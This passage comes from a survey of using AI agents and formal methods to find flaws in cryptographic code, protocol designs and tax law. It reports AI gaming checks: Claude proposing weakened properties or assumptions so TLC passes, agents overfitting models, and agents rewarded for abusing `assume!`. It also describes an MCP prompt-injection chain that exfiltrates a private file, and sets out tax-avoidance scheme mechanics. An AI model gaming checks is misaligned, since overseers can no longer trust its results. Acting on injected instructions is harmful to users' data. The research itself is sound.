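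Kobeissi accepted the invitation and published the three ML-KEM errors. He also objected that Bhargavan had discussed only two of the six vulnerabilities known at the time and had left out the repeating counter. Their accounts also conflict on how code changes are verified. Bhargavan writes that Cryspen accepts a change only after the code passes verification again, but a check that admits the slow modules without proof wouldn't have caught the false lemma.

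The audit's findings are mostly consistent with Bhargavan's general claim. Nine of the thirteen flaws were in unverified code, and in the ML-KEM cases the Rust code was correct. His narrower claim holds only if "verified code" excludes the specifications and the proofs that F\* never checked. Few users would read the term that way, since the documentation listed those modules as verified.

Cryspen fixed several of the problems. Its February advisory for libcrux credits Kobeissi with first reporting at least two of them, and an advisory for hpke-rs credits him with at least two more. Both are in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). Bhargavan later told *The Register* that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a flyingpenguin blog post that sides strongly with Kobeissi.

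### When the translation differs from the program

Kobeissi then examined hax, because the proofs about libcrux apply to the running program only if hax translates it faithfully. Hax translates Rust in 35 steps, and nobody has proved that these steps preserve the program's meaning. The title of *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) refers to verification that developers do carry out but that covers less than it appears to.

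He wrote five small cryptographic programs to demonstrate the problem. Each had to be valid Rust, pass through hax without warnings, and still pass ordinary tests such as encrypting and decrypting a message. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* explains where the programs and their translations came apart:

| Rust feature | In the running program | In the F\* model |
|---|---|---|
| addition that overflows, in a release build | the number silently wraps around | the program stops with an error |
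| `assume!` | does nothing | F\* accepts the stated condition as true |
| `while` loop without an extra annotation | runs normally | F\* can prove nothing about what the loop does |
| rotating the bits of a number | rotates them by the given amount | F\* knows only the type of the result |

The `assume!` case is the easiest to abuse. `assume!` lets developers add assumptions, so abusing it doesn't require a bug in the checker. One of the programs prepares a secret key for Ed25519, a signature scheme in which the key's highest bit must be 0. The program mistakenly sets this bit to 1, and the next line uses `assume!` to claim that it is 0. F\* can work out that the bit is 1, so the contradiction works like a proof of False for the rest of the function.

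The overflow case is less direct. The F\* model matches a debug build, which stops when a number gets too large. Developers usually release a faster build that continues with the wrong number. So a proof that covers every case in the model doesn't cover what happens in the released program when a caller breaks the precondition.

F\* fully verified three of the five programs. The other two contain `while` loops, and F\* failed on them because of an unrelated limitation of its solver. Kobeissi notes that projects using hax usually admit such modules, so this failure would not necessarily warn anyone. He told the maintainers about the loop problem before publishing, and says a one-line change would fix the default behind it.

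Kobeissi designed these programs as demonstrations, and they don't show that libcrux has the same faults. The program in the bit-rotation example is correct, but the proof would also have succeeded if it rotated by the wrong amount. Kobeissi also found that hax works as intended on simpler code, such as arithmetic with clear limits and loops that run a fixed number of times.

The `assume!` trick would be a serious problem if an AI agent wrote the code and its annotations, and the agent's developers rewarded it for getting F\* to accept them. A reviewer could search Rust code for `assume!`, much as DafnyCert's validator screens for similar shortcuts, though Cryspen's developers may have legitimate reasons to use it. The differences in overflow and loops are harder to search for because ordinary code contains both.

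### Turning fuzz tests into proofs

One way to avoid trusting a translation is to prove properties of the compiled program itself. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude did this for 123 open-source libraries.

The project started from existing fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. A fuzz test is a short program that passes an arbitrary input to part of a library. Claude turned the usual expectation that nothing crashes into a formal specification. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, the specification requires the program to exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude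 proved this for 239 fuzz tests in a few weeks.

The proofs total about 180 million lines, and a typical proof has around 600,000, according to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report from РБК-Украина. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

The project found hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed, according to РБК-Украина. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, a combination a fuzzer would rarely try. In another, a counter dropped below zero during decompression, which could make the program write outside its permitted memory. Claude also fixed bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs.

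This work combines attack and defence. Claude sometimes failed to prove that a program never crashes because the program does crash, and the failed proof then helped to locate the bug. However, the target was the running code, not a specification written by someone else.

Choosing crashes as the thing to rule out also made the specifications easier to get right. The people who want a library to sort records or decode images may disagree about details, but almost none of them want it to corrupt memory. The price is that the specifications leave out most of what a library is for:

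- They don't require the right output, except where a fuzz test contains an assertion about it. A decompressor that returned an empty file every time could pass many of them.
- They cover only the parts of a library that the chosen fuzz tests reach, and only inputs under 64 MB.
- They describe programs that run a single thread and include all their libraries in one file. Many real programs run several threads at once or load libraries while running.
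- They apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design. Most computers and phones use other processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions.

The proofs also depend on mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. Because the proofs are about compiled code, they can't succeed if a compiler bug or a mistake in a library included in the file makes the program crash in the model. That would include a bug like the one in Lean's runtime, which lean-zip's proofs didn't cover. But if the model of Linux is wrong about what happens when a program reads a file, the proof may not hold on a real machine.

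People still have to check that the models match a real computer and that the specifications capture what the fuzz tests were meant to test. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic invited independent verification but does not mention any completed outside review. Anthropic is releasing the previously unpublished trusted components, the specifications that Claude could not prove, and the proofs for programs that needed no changes. If Claude had to repair a program, a proof about the corrected version doesn't protect users who still run the old one.

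*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a less formal use of the same idea. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize the code of a software kit for building agents. After a couple of short prompts, the model produced 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions, where the result depends on the order in which simultaneous operations finish. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, accept that the bugs were real. They object to treating such a run as evidence that the remaining code is correct, because the model that found the bugs also chose the assumptions and decided what to leave out.

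## Protocol models: design flaws found and details left out

Choosing what to leave out of a model is also a problem with protocols, the rules by which several computers or devices cooperate. A protocol's design can be wrong before anyone writes code, so engineers often check a formal model of it. They have to decide what each participant, including the dishonest ones, can do in the model, and a proof covers only the behavior they include.

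### A small model with a lying sender

TLA+ is a language for describing a system as a state machine. A TLA+ model lists the variables that make up a state, their starting values, and the actions that can change them. An invariant is a property that must hold in every state the system can reach. The model checker TLC searches for a sequence of steps that breaks an invariant.

Suppose Carol has to send Alice and Bob the same answer, "yes" or "no". The variables are the messages sent so far and the answer that each receiver has accepted. In one action, Carol picks an answer and sends it to both. In another, a receiver who hasn't yet accepted an answer accepts one from Carol. The invariant, agreement, is that Alice and Bob never accept different answers. TLC finds no violation.

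Now let Carol send either answer to either person. The receivers' rules and the invariant stay the same, but TLC prints a counterexample:

| Step | Action | Alice has accepted | Bob has accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carol sends "yes" to Alice | nothing | nothing |
| 2 | Carol sends "no" to Bob | nothing | nothing |
| 3 | Alice accepts "yes" | yes | nothing |
| 4 | Bob accepts "no" | yes | no |

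The theorem is true of the model in which Carol is honest, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the protocol always guarantees agreement, when it does so only if nobody lies. In the notation used earlier, R contains Carol's lie and M does not, so R ⊆ M fails.

### The flaw in a faster broadcast

Real protocols for this task have to work even if some participants are Byzantine, which means that they may lie, stay silent or tell different people different things. Polianskii (2026), in *Optimistic Reliable Broadcast in Three Steps*, gives the usual requirements for reliable broadcast, in which one party sends a value to all the others:

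- Validity: if the broadcaster is honest, every honest party eventually delivers its value, which means accepting it as final.
- Agreement: no two honest parties deliver different values.
- Totality: if one honest party delivers a value, every honest party eventually does.

Gabriel Bracha's standard protocol for reliable broadcast takes three rounds of messages. *Optimistic, Signature-Free Reliable Broadcast and Its Applications* (Shrestha, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a protocol that needs only two when few parties misbehave, and three otherwise. The paper won an award at CCS, a major computer security conference. It included a TLA+ model, in which the model checker TLC had found no violation within fixed bounds.

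*Verifying Consensus Protocols from LLM-assisted TLA+* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) reports that the protocol violates totality. The paper studies five reliable broadcast protocols, including this one, using TLAssist, a tool in which a language model helps write the TLA+.

The original rules show how totality can fail. Take ten parties, of which up to three may be faulty. Each honest party sends at most one message of each kind, and the thresholds are:

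| What a party does | What it must have received |
|---|---|
| echo a value | the broadcaster's proposal |
| vote for the value | 5 echoes |
| declare itself ready | 6 echoes, 6 votes or 4 ready messages |
| deliver the value | 7 echoes or 7 ready messages |

Suppose the broadcaster and two helpers are faulty, and network delays determine which messages each party sees first. The following can then happen:

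1. The broadcaster proposes "yes" to four honest parties and "no" to the other three. Each honest party echoes what it received, and the helpers echo both values.
2. "No" now has five echoes, three of them honest. Four honest parties see these first and vote "no".
3. "Yes" has six echoes, four of them honest. Four honest parties see all six and declare themselves ready for "yes".
4. The remaining three honest parties see six votes for "no", two of them from the helpers, and declare themselves ready for "no".
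5. The three faulty parties send "yes" ready messages to just one honest party. It now has seven and delivers "yes".

If the faulty parties then stop sending messages, nobody else ever delivers, because the other honest parties have only four ready messages for "yes" and three for "no", and everyone has already sent the one they are allowed.

Honest parties can end up ready for different values only if at least three parties are faulty, which requires at least ten parties in all. TLC would therefore have found nothing wrong in a model with four or seven parties.

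On 24 May, six days after Cao and colleagues' paper appeared, Shrestha and colleagues released a corrected protocol that adds a kind of message called an ack. Each party sends only one ack, after receiving enough echoes or votes, and declares itself ready only after receiving enough acks for the same value. Any two sufficiently large groups of acks have an honest sender in common, so honest parties can't become ready for different values through acks. Shrestha and colleagues gave machine-checked proofs that the new version is correct for any number of parties. The correction raised the normal delivery time from three rounds to four, but Polianskii has since designed a protocol that needs only three.

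### What the language model contributed

Cao and colleagues say the main difficulty is modelling malicious participants. If the model allows too few lies, TLC misses attacks, and if it allows too many, TLC has too many states to explore.

In Shrestha and colleagues' corrected TLA+ model, a faulty party may send any of five kinds of message, with any value, to any honest party. With two values and four parties, one of them faulty, this allows 30 possible hostile messages and about a billion combinations of them. With ten parties, three of them faulty, it allows 210 messages and about 10⁶³ combinations. Because there are so many, whoever writes the model has to leave out hostile messages that make no difference without leaving out any that could break the protocol.

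TLAssist only partly automates this work. Cao and colleagues designed a structured workflow and a data format specifically for broadcast protocols, to improve the prompts for a language model that helps write the TLA+. They judge the resulting models better than many public TLA+ models, including some by experts. They also found that the error traces produced by small changes to a protocol could help non-experts understand why the original rules are needed.

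The experts chose the protocols and the properties to check, and they had to establish that the violation was a flaw in the design and not in their model. Shrestha and colleagues thank Chenxu Wang, who worked on TLAssist, for identifying "a subtle termination issue", but they don't mention the tool. The case is good evidence that a language model can help experts find a flaw that the protocol's designers had missed despite their own model checking, but it doesn't show that a language model would have found the flaw by itself.

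### From written rules to attacks on real devices

Fang, Liu and Xing (2026) automated more of the process in *Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning*. Their tool, LL-Verifier, takes a protocol description in ordinary language and a security goal. They tested it on the rules for who may control household devices such as smart locks and robot vacuums.

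Language-model agents translate the description into Les, a small language that Fang and colleagues designed for this purpose. Les has fixed forms for the participants, what each one knows, and the events that can change what they know. For example, a rule can specify that when a user sends the manufacturer's server a device's binding key, the server records the key and links the device to that user. A compiler then translates the Les code for an existing model checker, which searches for sequences of events that violate the goal.

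Les also distinguishes rules that a participant will certainly follow from rules they may ignore. Many older tools assume an attacker who controls the network, but the attacker on a smart lock could be a former guest with a valid account. LL-Verifier users can describe such an attacker by choosing which participants to trust.

LL-Verifier found 35 logic flaws in 27 devices, 30 of them previously unknown. Fang and colleagues ran proof-of-concept attacks for all 30 on devices they owned. Fourteen vendors, including Philips and August, acknowledged flaws and began releasing patches, as did the organisation that manages the smart-home standard Matter. These confirmations show that the flaws were real, but they don't show how many others the tool missed. A person supplied the security goal, so the agents didn't have to work out what the designers intended.

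Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, studied protocols that AI agents themselves use to call tools and delegate work. One of the five was the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to files and online services. Their tool, AgentThread, works in several steps:

1. People collect the protocol documents, and software with machine assistance extracts the rules, recording whether each one is mandatory or only recommended. If a rule has two readings, the model allows both.
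2. A compiler turns the accepted rules into TLA+, and TLC looks for violations of security properties.
3. The researchers check whether each counterexample comes from the protocol, from a modelling error or from ambiguous text.
4. Where possible, AgentThread replays the counterexample on the software that developers use to build agents.

The study reports 35 findings about the protocol documents, supported by 80 tests on real software. It also identifies 30 failures that appear only when protocols or servers are used together. In an attack that motivated the study, an agent uses one MCP server to fetch a web page containing hidden instructions. The agent follows them, reads a private file through another server, and sends the contents to the attacker. Each message is valid, and no single server is responsible for preventing the sequence.

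Some of the 35 findings concern recommendations, and others concern protections that Zheng and colleagues think a protocol should have but that its documents never mention. The researchers label these separately and count a failure as a protocol violation only if the text makes the rule mandatory. A replay can show that software behaves dangerously, but not whether the protocol should have forbidden that behavior.

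### Reciting the textbook

Language models do worse when the system differs from a well-known textbook version. Raft is a protocol that lets a group of servers keep identical logs even if some crash, and etcd is a database that uses it. Researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ model of etcd's Raft code. The result passed the syntax check and ran in TLC, but it was essentially the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper, with very little specific to etcd. They describe this in an article published by SIGOPS, a professional group for computer systems researchers.

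SysMoBench tests how well language models write TLA+ models of eleven real systems. It checks whether each TLA+ model follows the language's syntax, runs in TLC, conforms to recorded runs of the real code, and satisfies the required properties. Most leading language models score close to 100% on syntax, but even the latest ones average only about 46% on conformance and 41% on the required properties.

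Claude Sonnet's model of how ZooKeeper servers elect a leader contained two typical errors. In the real code, a server's new vote replaces its old one, but Claude's model kept both, so TLC could report problems in situations that never occur. The real code also lets a server catch up when it receives a message from a later election round. Claude's model blocked such messages, so TLC couldn't explore states that the real system enters in every round.

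An attacker loses more when a model leaves out states the real system can reach than when it includes states the system can't reach. Someone can test a false alarm on the real system and discard it, but checking the model can't reveal a bug in a state it leaves out. If an agent reproduces the textbook version of Raft, TLC will probably find nothing, because experts have studied that version for years. Any new bug is likely to be in the details that etcd's developers changed. Different language models may also reproduce the same textbook version, since their training data includes many of the same public examples.

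*RFC2TLA+* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool that uses a language model to build TLA+ models from internet standards. The tool checks every state, transition and invariant that the language model proposes before adding it to the TLA+ model. It detected 69 of 84 flaws planted in 14 real standards. To rule out memorized answers, the paper also tests the tool on three artificial standards written for the purpose, where it detected 16 of 18 planted flaws. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, but memorization alone can't explain the result on the artificial standards.

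People leave out details too. Ding and colleagues examined the hand-made reference models in an earlier benchmark and found that the one for TCP lacked a connection-closing transition that the standard explicitly describes. A language model that reproduced this reference would also have left out the transition.

### Explaining a counterexample away

An agent that finds a counterexample may not treat it as a flaw. Hillel Wayne, a TLA+ consultant, tried Claude 3.7 for *AI is a gamechanger for TLA+ users* (Computer Things, 2025). Claude was good at correcting syntax and could accurately explain error traces of more than 20 steps. But when TLC found a race condition, Claude often suggested changing the property to allow race conditions or adding an assumption that they never happen.

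Both changes make the check pass without changing the system. Declaring the race acceptable enlarges S, the set of behaviours the specification allows, and creates a loophole. Assuming the race never happens shrinks M, so the model omits something the real system does. A real fix would add a mechanism, such as a lock, that prevents the race. An attacker who makes either change has found a witness and discarded it. This is a natural mistake for an agent that is trying to make TLC succeed, when an attacker's job is to make it fail.

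Claude 3.7 is an old model, but Wayne's *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (March 2026) describes a related problem. It examines an AI-written specification that permits a data import if the policy allows unsigned data or the data is signed. One of the specification's properties is that the import must fail if the policy forbids unsigned data and the data is unsigned. This property restates the definition, so it holds however badly the rest of the system behaves. Wayne and a client also couldn't get Claude to write a good liveness property, which requires that something eventually happens. Totality is a liveness property, so an agent with the same weakness might not have thought to check it.

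*TLA-Prover* describes an automatic test that can catch some empty properties. It makes a small change to a property and requires TLC to find a violation. If TLC finds none, the original property was probably true whatever the system did.

### Making it harder to cheat

Specula, a later tool from the SysMoBench team, uses coding agents to write TLA+ models of existing software and check them. According to SIGOPS, it gets full conformance and invariant scores on the current SysMoBench tasks. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) explain in *Specula* that agents often overfit, meaning they change a model just enough to accept the recorded runs.

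In one example, an agent modelling the Raft code in the database Kudu wrote a model that let a server overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived. The real code overwrites entries only if they conflict. The model accepted every recorded run, but it let a delayed message erase an entry that the servers had already committed. Specula caught the error by also checking the model against the invariant that servers never disagree about committed entries.

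Specula's agents also have to cite evidence for each invariant, such as code, comments or past bug reports. This requirement led an agent to write a weaker invariant for MongoDB than the standard Raft one. Raft normally requires committed entries to be on disk, but MongoDB's developers let users relax this for speed. The agent found that change in the project's history and wrote the invariant to match. With the standard invariant, TLC would have reported a deliberate choice as a bug.

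When TLC finds a violation, an agent tries to reproduce it by running the real code. The agent may control the timing of events but may not alter the program's logic or start from an illegal state. In 48 systems, Specula found 249 bugs, 207 of them new, and reproduced every one in the code. TLC exposed 200 of them, and the agents noticed the others while reading and modelling the code. Cheng and colleagues have reported 89 bugs to developers, who have confirmed 68 and fixed 24. These bugs are mostly in implementations, whereas TLAssist exposed a design flaw.

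An agent can still mistake a real bug for a modelling error and change the model to exclude it. Cheng and colleagues expect the comparison with recorded runs to catch this mistake, because the model would reject something the real code does. But the comparison works only if one of those runs reaches the faulty state. A bug that appears only under unusual timing may not show up in any recorded run, and finding such bugs is the main reason to use a model checker.

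## Tax law: searching formalized statutes for avoidance schemes

Tax advisers search the law for loopholes much as a model checker searches a protocol for flaws. Legislatures usually write tax rules with some purpose in mind, and clients pay lawyers and accountants to find arrangements that comply with the wording but defeat that purpose. *Hacking the Tax Code*, an essay published on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, compares these advisers to hackers who read every line of a program for bugs to exploit.

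This makes tax law a useful test for an AI attacker. The rules are public, tax agencies publish lists of past schemes, and a loophole's value can be measured in dollars. But the intent behind a provision can be hard to establish. Lobbyists get some provisions into the law to lower their clients' taxes, and the essay does not count this as hacking the tax code.

### Turning a statute into a planning problem

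*Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) tested whether a computer search could find the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that multinational companies used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax. The scheme relied partly on the British legal tradition, in which a company's legal location depends more on where its managers are than on where it operates. An Irish company run from Bermuda could therefore escape Irish tax. Routing the money through a Dutch company helped it reach Bermuda with little tax taken.

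The researchers wrote the relevant law in Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Their model has four parts:

- A state records where each company is based and managed, which company is its parent, and who owns or licenses a patent.
- An action creates a subsidiary, licenses the patent or transfers it. Each country's corporate law determines when an action is available and what it changes.
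- A tax return multiplies each company's taxable income by a rate, after deductions and exemptions. If several reductions apply, the company takes the largest.
- A plan's score is the group's profit after tax, minus the cost of setting up the companies.

A tax reduction becomes a list of conditions. For example, a reduction for holding companies based in Ireland but managed elsewhere becomes `based(C, ireland), not(managed(C, ireland)), companyType(C, holding)`.

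The group starts as one US company with a technology patent. It can earn $700 million in the United States, $300 million in Germany, $100 million in the Netherlands, $30 million in Ireland and nothing in Bermuda. A company that licenses the patent to another charges 90% of the licensee's revenue, including any sublicensing fees.

Suppose an Irish company managed from Bermuda licenses the patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it to a US company and a German company. Those two together earn $1,000 million and pay $900 million of it to the Dutch company. The Dutch company adds its own $100 million and pays 90% of the total, again $900 million, to the Irish company. Before tax, $900 million of the group's $1,130 million has reached the company run from Bermuda.

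The search expands 1,000 states per round for about 50 rounds. At first it favours states close to the starting point, then gradually gives more weight to profitable ones, up to a third by the end. Fratrič and colleagues wanted both ordinary and lucrative plans in the sample so that they could compare them.

### What the search found

The researchers kept the plans in which the group earns revenue in all four countries. The group does the same business under each of these plans, so an ideal tax system would leave it with about the same profit. But when the researchers sorted the plans by profit, the profit fell in sharp steps that divided the plans into four segments.

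Plans in the most profitable segment applied two Dutch provisions on dealings with low-tax jurisdictions about 2.9 times each on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.6 times in the other segments. They also used British-style incorporation in 18% of their steps, compared with 9% to 14% in the other segments, but Fratrič and colleagues considered this difference too weak to identify the Irish half of the scheme.

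They therefore ran a program that learns logical rules from examples. It compared plans above a profit threshold with the rest to find patterns in who owned, licensed and managed what. The strongest parts of the learned rule describe the core of the real scheme, in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licenses the patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it to others.

About 83% of the plans that the rule flagged were above the threshold, and the rule caught about 67% of all the plans above it. The paper gives 67% as the specificity and 99.4% as the sensitivity, but its F1 score of 0.743 is consistent with these figures only if the labels are swapped. A law that banned everything the rule flags would also ban some arrangements that the researchers had classed as compliant. The researchers leave any change in the law to human policymakers.

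If two plans accomplish the same business and result in very different amounts of tax, the provisions that cause the difference are worth examining. But as with DafnyCert's second program, someone still has to decide whether the author meant to allow the difference.

The experiment rediscovered a famous scheme. Fratrič and colleagues knew what they were looking for and supplied the dozen or so legal sources, the countries and the actions that the scheme needs. The search still had to combine these, but the result is little evidence that the method could find an unknown scheme in a full tax code. Language models only translated English descriptions into Prolog, and no AI agent did the searching. The models made enough mistakes that the researchers call translation the main bottleneck.

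### Giving language models the text of the law

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested language models on tax schemes without formalizing the statutes. The researchers collected 36 known US schemes, 29 of them from a public list kept by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The public descriptions leave out the details, so tax lawyers spent at least nine hours on each scheme working out the steps. The researchers then gave the models three tasks.

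| Task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a scheme arguably works | o3, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 | accepted 34 or 35 of the 36 real schemes, but also 12, 20 and 14 of 36 sabotaged ones |
| Fill in one missing step | the same three | at best, slightly over half fully right |
| Devise a scheme from the facts, goals and relevant laws | o1-preview, Claude 3.5 | 11 and 7 of 36 fully workable |

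In the sabotaged versions, the researchers had replaced one step so that the scheme had to fail. The models often accepted these versions anyway, and in earlier drafts they had invented facts to make the schemes work. An attacker that made these mistakes would give a tax agency a flood of false alarms. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores shouldn't be read as a limit on current models.

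One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, which passes its gains and losses on to its investors, and a straddle, a pair of opposite bets in which one side gains what the other loses. Suppose the taxpayer owns 90% of the fund and the two bets gain and lose $100:

1. The fund closes the losing bet, and the taxpayer reports $90 of the loss.
2. Other investors put in money, which reduces the taxpayer's share to 10%.
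3. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning bet, and the taxpayer reports $10 of the gain.

The taxpayer now has a net loss of $80 to deduct, although the bets together lost nothing. Closing both bets in the same tax year avoids the restrictions Congress had placed on straddles. The other investors report most of the gain, so the scheme saves tax overall only if they pay a lower rate.

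Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier description of the model's scheme. The model's prompt, however, contained the laws behind a known scheme that also used common trust funds and straddles, so someone had already picked the few relevant pages out of hundreds of thousands.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 real sets of rules in which authorities had later closed loopholes, and removed the fixes. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, to score well under the old rules in a simulation, without asking it to find loopholes. Its strategies exploited the loopholes behind 61% of the later fixes. For rules on international profit shifting, the figure was 80%, though it ranged from 60% to 100% across training settings.

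Training added less than these figures suggest, because the untrained model already found 54% across all 32 sets of rules with the same number of attempts. The loopholes were public, so the model may have read about them. Another language model ran the simulation and decided which strategies matched which fixes, but its decisions agreed with human reviewers' on 93 of 100 pairs. The experiment is good evidence that a model can exploit known kinds of loophole without being told to, and weaker evidence that it can discover new ones.

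### One statute, two answers

A statute can also contradict itself. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) studies Section 121 of the US tax code, which covers profits from selling a home. One person can keep up to $250,000 of the profit untaxed, and a married couple up to $500,000, if they meet conditions that include owning and living in the home for two years. Someone who has to sell early, for example because of a new job, gets a reduced limit. For couples, the statute reduces the individual or joint limit, "whichever is applicable", but doesn't make clear which applies when only one spouse qualifies in full.

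Suppose the husband qualifies in full and the wife has completed m of the required 24 months. The two readings give these limits:

- Separate limits, added together: $250,000 + $250,000 × m/24
- One joint limit, reduced: $500,000 × m/24

The two readings differ by $250,000 × (1 − m/24), where m is the number of months the wife has lived there. At 12 months, the couple can exclude $375,000 on one reading and $250,000 on the other. At 24 months, the difference disappears.

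The researchers asked GPT-4o to find the inconsistency, using three prompts. It failed when they asked for any inconsistency in the section, and it named the wrong conflict when they hinted that two rules conflicted. It succeeded only when they pointed it to the words "whichever is applicable". Adding Prolog rules to the prompts didn't help it succeed on more of them. A separate Prolog program reported the conflict every time. It also searched for further cases by itself and found that the readings differed whenever one spouse fell short of 24 months.

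Yadamsuren and colleagues conclude that logic programs should do the reasoning and language models should help to write them. But their comparison is lopsided, because they had encoded both of the conflicting readings in the program. The legal scholar Sarah Lawsky had already found the inconsistency and published a formal model of it. The first Prolog program, written with GPT-4o's help, contained only one of the two readings, so it could not have detected any conflict between them. They added the second reading after GPT-5 compared the program with Lawsky's model, which also exposed three other errors. The program then reliably found the conflict.

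The wording of the task still matters for models newer than GPT-4o. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, gave six models tax cases with contradictory facts, such as a couple who file both jointly and separately. The four models that were most accurate on ordinary cases usually calculated a tax bill as if nothing were wrong. When asked to check the facts, the same four models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Sosso and colleagues' agents likewise missed faults in specifications while trying to satisfy them. The contradictions in the tax cases were in the facts, and a conflict between two legal provisions may be harder to spot.

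### From the formal model to the law as applied

The conflict in Section 121 has little practical effect because an IRS regulation adopted the separate limits, so the couple in the example can exclude $375,000. An attacker who formalized only the statute would report a real flaw in its text that the regulation had already resolved. Tax law also includes rulings and court decisions, and a formal model that omits them can contain schemes that no longer work.

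Courts create a larger gap. A verifier passes a program that exploits a weak contract, however absurd the result, but a judge can reject a tax scheme that follows the wording of the statute. Under substance-over-form doctrines, a court may tax an arrangement according to what it achieved economically, regardless of how the documents describe it. Such doctrines are hard to write as Prolog conditions because they depend on what a transaction really was, and Fratrič and colleagues' list of laws includes none of them. The straddle scheme looks vulnerable to such a challenge, since the taxpayer deducts a loss on bets that lost nothing. A tax expert gave the scheme the top mark, which meant that it worked under the laws in the prompt and made basic commercial sense. Blair-Stanek and colleagues found no court ruling on it.

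A scheme can be worth using even if a court would reject it. Blair-Stanek and colleagues call a scheme "correct" if it would survive in court and "viable" if it has enough legal basis that a taxpayer who discloses it may avoid penalties. Many schemes are only viable, and their users hope not to be audited. A tax agency therefore has reason to look for these schemes too.

Some legal terms, such as "gift", are deliberately vague (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024). A programmer who formalizes such a term has to choose a definition, and that choice can create an avoidance scheme that exists only in the formal model or hide a real one. Lawsky (2024), in *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations*, favours writing tax law in executable form but doesn't argue that law could consist entirely of code. Fratrič and colleagues let users add competing interpretations, but their model then assumes that the taxpayer gets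 the most favourable reduction available, which a tax inspector might dispute.

Errors in translating statutes and facts into code add to the uncertainty. In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) had language models write Prolog programs from statutes and case facts. On the hardest federal tax calculations, the best model got 44.4% right, and many of the wrong programs ran without an error message. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem by using statutes translated by hand and having the models translate only the facts.

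Such translation errors are especially troublesome when the search minimizes tax. If a translation leaves out a condition on a deduction, plans that wrongly claim the deduction will rank highest, and an expert has to discard them. Adding a condition that isn't in the statute is worse, as with protocol models, because it can hide a real scheme.

A tax authority could test a bill for loopholes before it becomes law, and an adviser could use the same tools to find loopholes for clients after it passes. Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, expects machines to be able to find loopholes before lawyers do. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 schemes to IRS researchers but published only five, partly to keep the rest from people who want to help taxpayers avoid tax. Model refusals offer limited protection, since Liu and colleagues found that models often refused a direct request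 to hack a set of rules but almost never refused when the task was to earn a high score under them.

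## How AI attackers compare with human experts

Organisations that pay people to look for flaws in designs, proofs and laws need to know whether an AI attacker would find more than they do. We can't tell from the cases so far, because people and agents attacked different things with different information. For example, the Claude agent that attacked lean-zip never saw a specification, while Kobeissi found errors in libcrux's specifications by comparing them with the standard.

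A fair comparison would give both sides the same specification, background documents and budget, and neither side would know the answers in advance. A judge who didn't know where each report came from would decide which flaws were real. The results would include the number of valid flaws and false alarms, the severity of the flaws, and the total money and time spent, including the hours people spend checking reports. Leaving out any of these can change which side seems to win. For example, an attacker that files 100 reports and is right ten times finds twice as many flaws as one that files five correct reports, but someone also has to check its 90 false alarms.

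Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of this kind on formal specifications. Several studies come near it.

### One reviewer and a team of proof agents

The closest is by Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuXSpec*, who used AI models to write Lean specifications for programming puzzles and checked 300 of them in two ways. Each specification states its postcondition twice, once as a logical statement and once as a program that Lean can run on test cases. AI agents tried to prove that the two versions always agree. One of the researchers also compared every specification with the puzzle's description, without consulting a model. Together they found 14 specification errors:

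| Who found the error | Errors |
|---|---|
| only the reviewer | 9 |
| both | 3 |
| only the agents | 2 |

In the nine cases that only the reviewer found, both versions of the postcondition contained the same misunderstanding, so the agents correctly proved them equivalent. One of the two errors that the reviewer missed was in the bracketing of a formula that looks right to a human reader. The author meant "for every i, if i < n, then A holds exactly when B does", but Lean parsed it as "for every i, 'if i < n then A' holds exactly when B does", which no output could satisfy.

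The reviewer found 12 errors and the agents found five, but their tasks differed. The agents had to prove that two formal statements matched, and nobody asked them to compare either statement with the English description. An agent with the reviewer's instructions might have done much better.

### Experts first, AI second

In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to compare formal statements with their sources. Over ten months, mathematicians with Lean experience formalized the main results of 50 papers from the Annals, a leading mathematics journal, and then reviewed the statements in depth. Three AI audits followed this review, two with Claude Fable 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompt encouraged the models to test special cases and look for easy proofs or disproofs.

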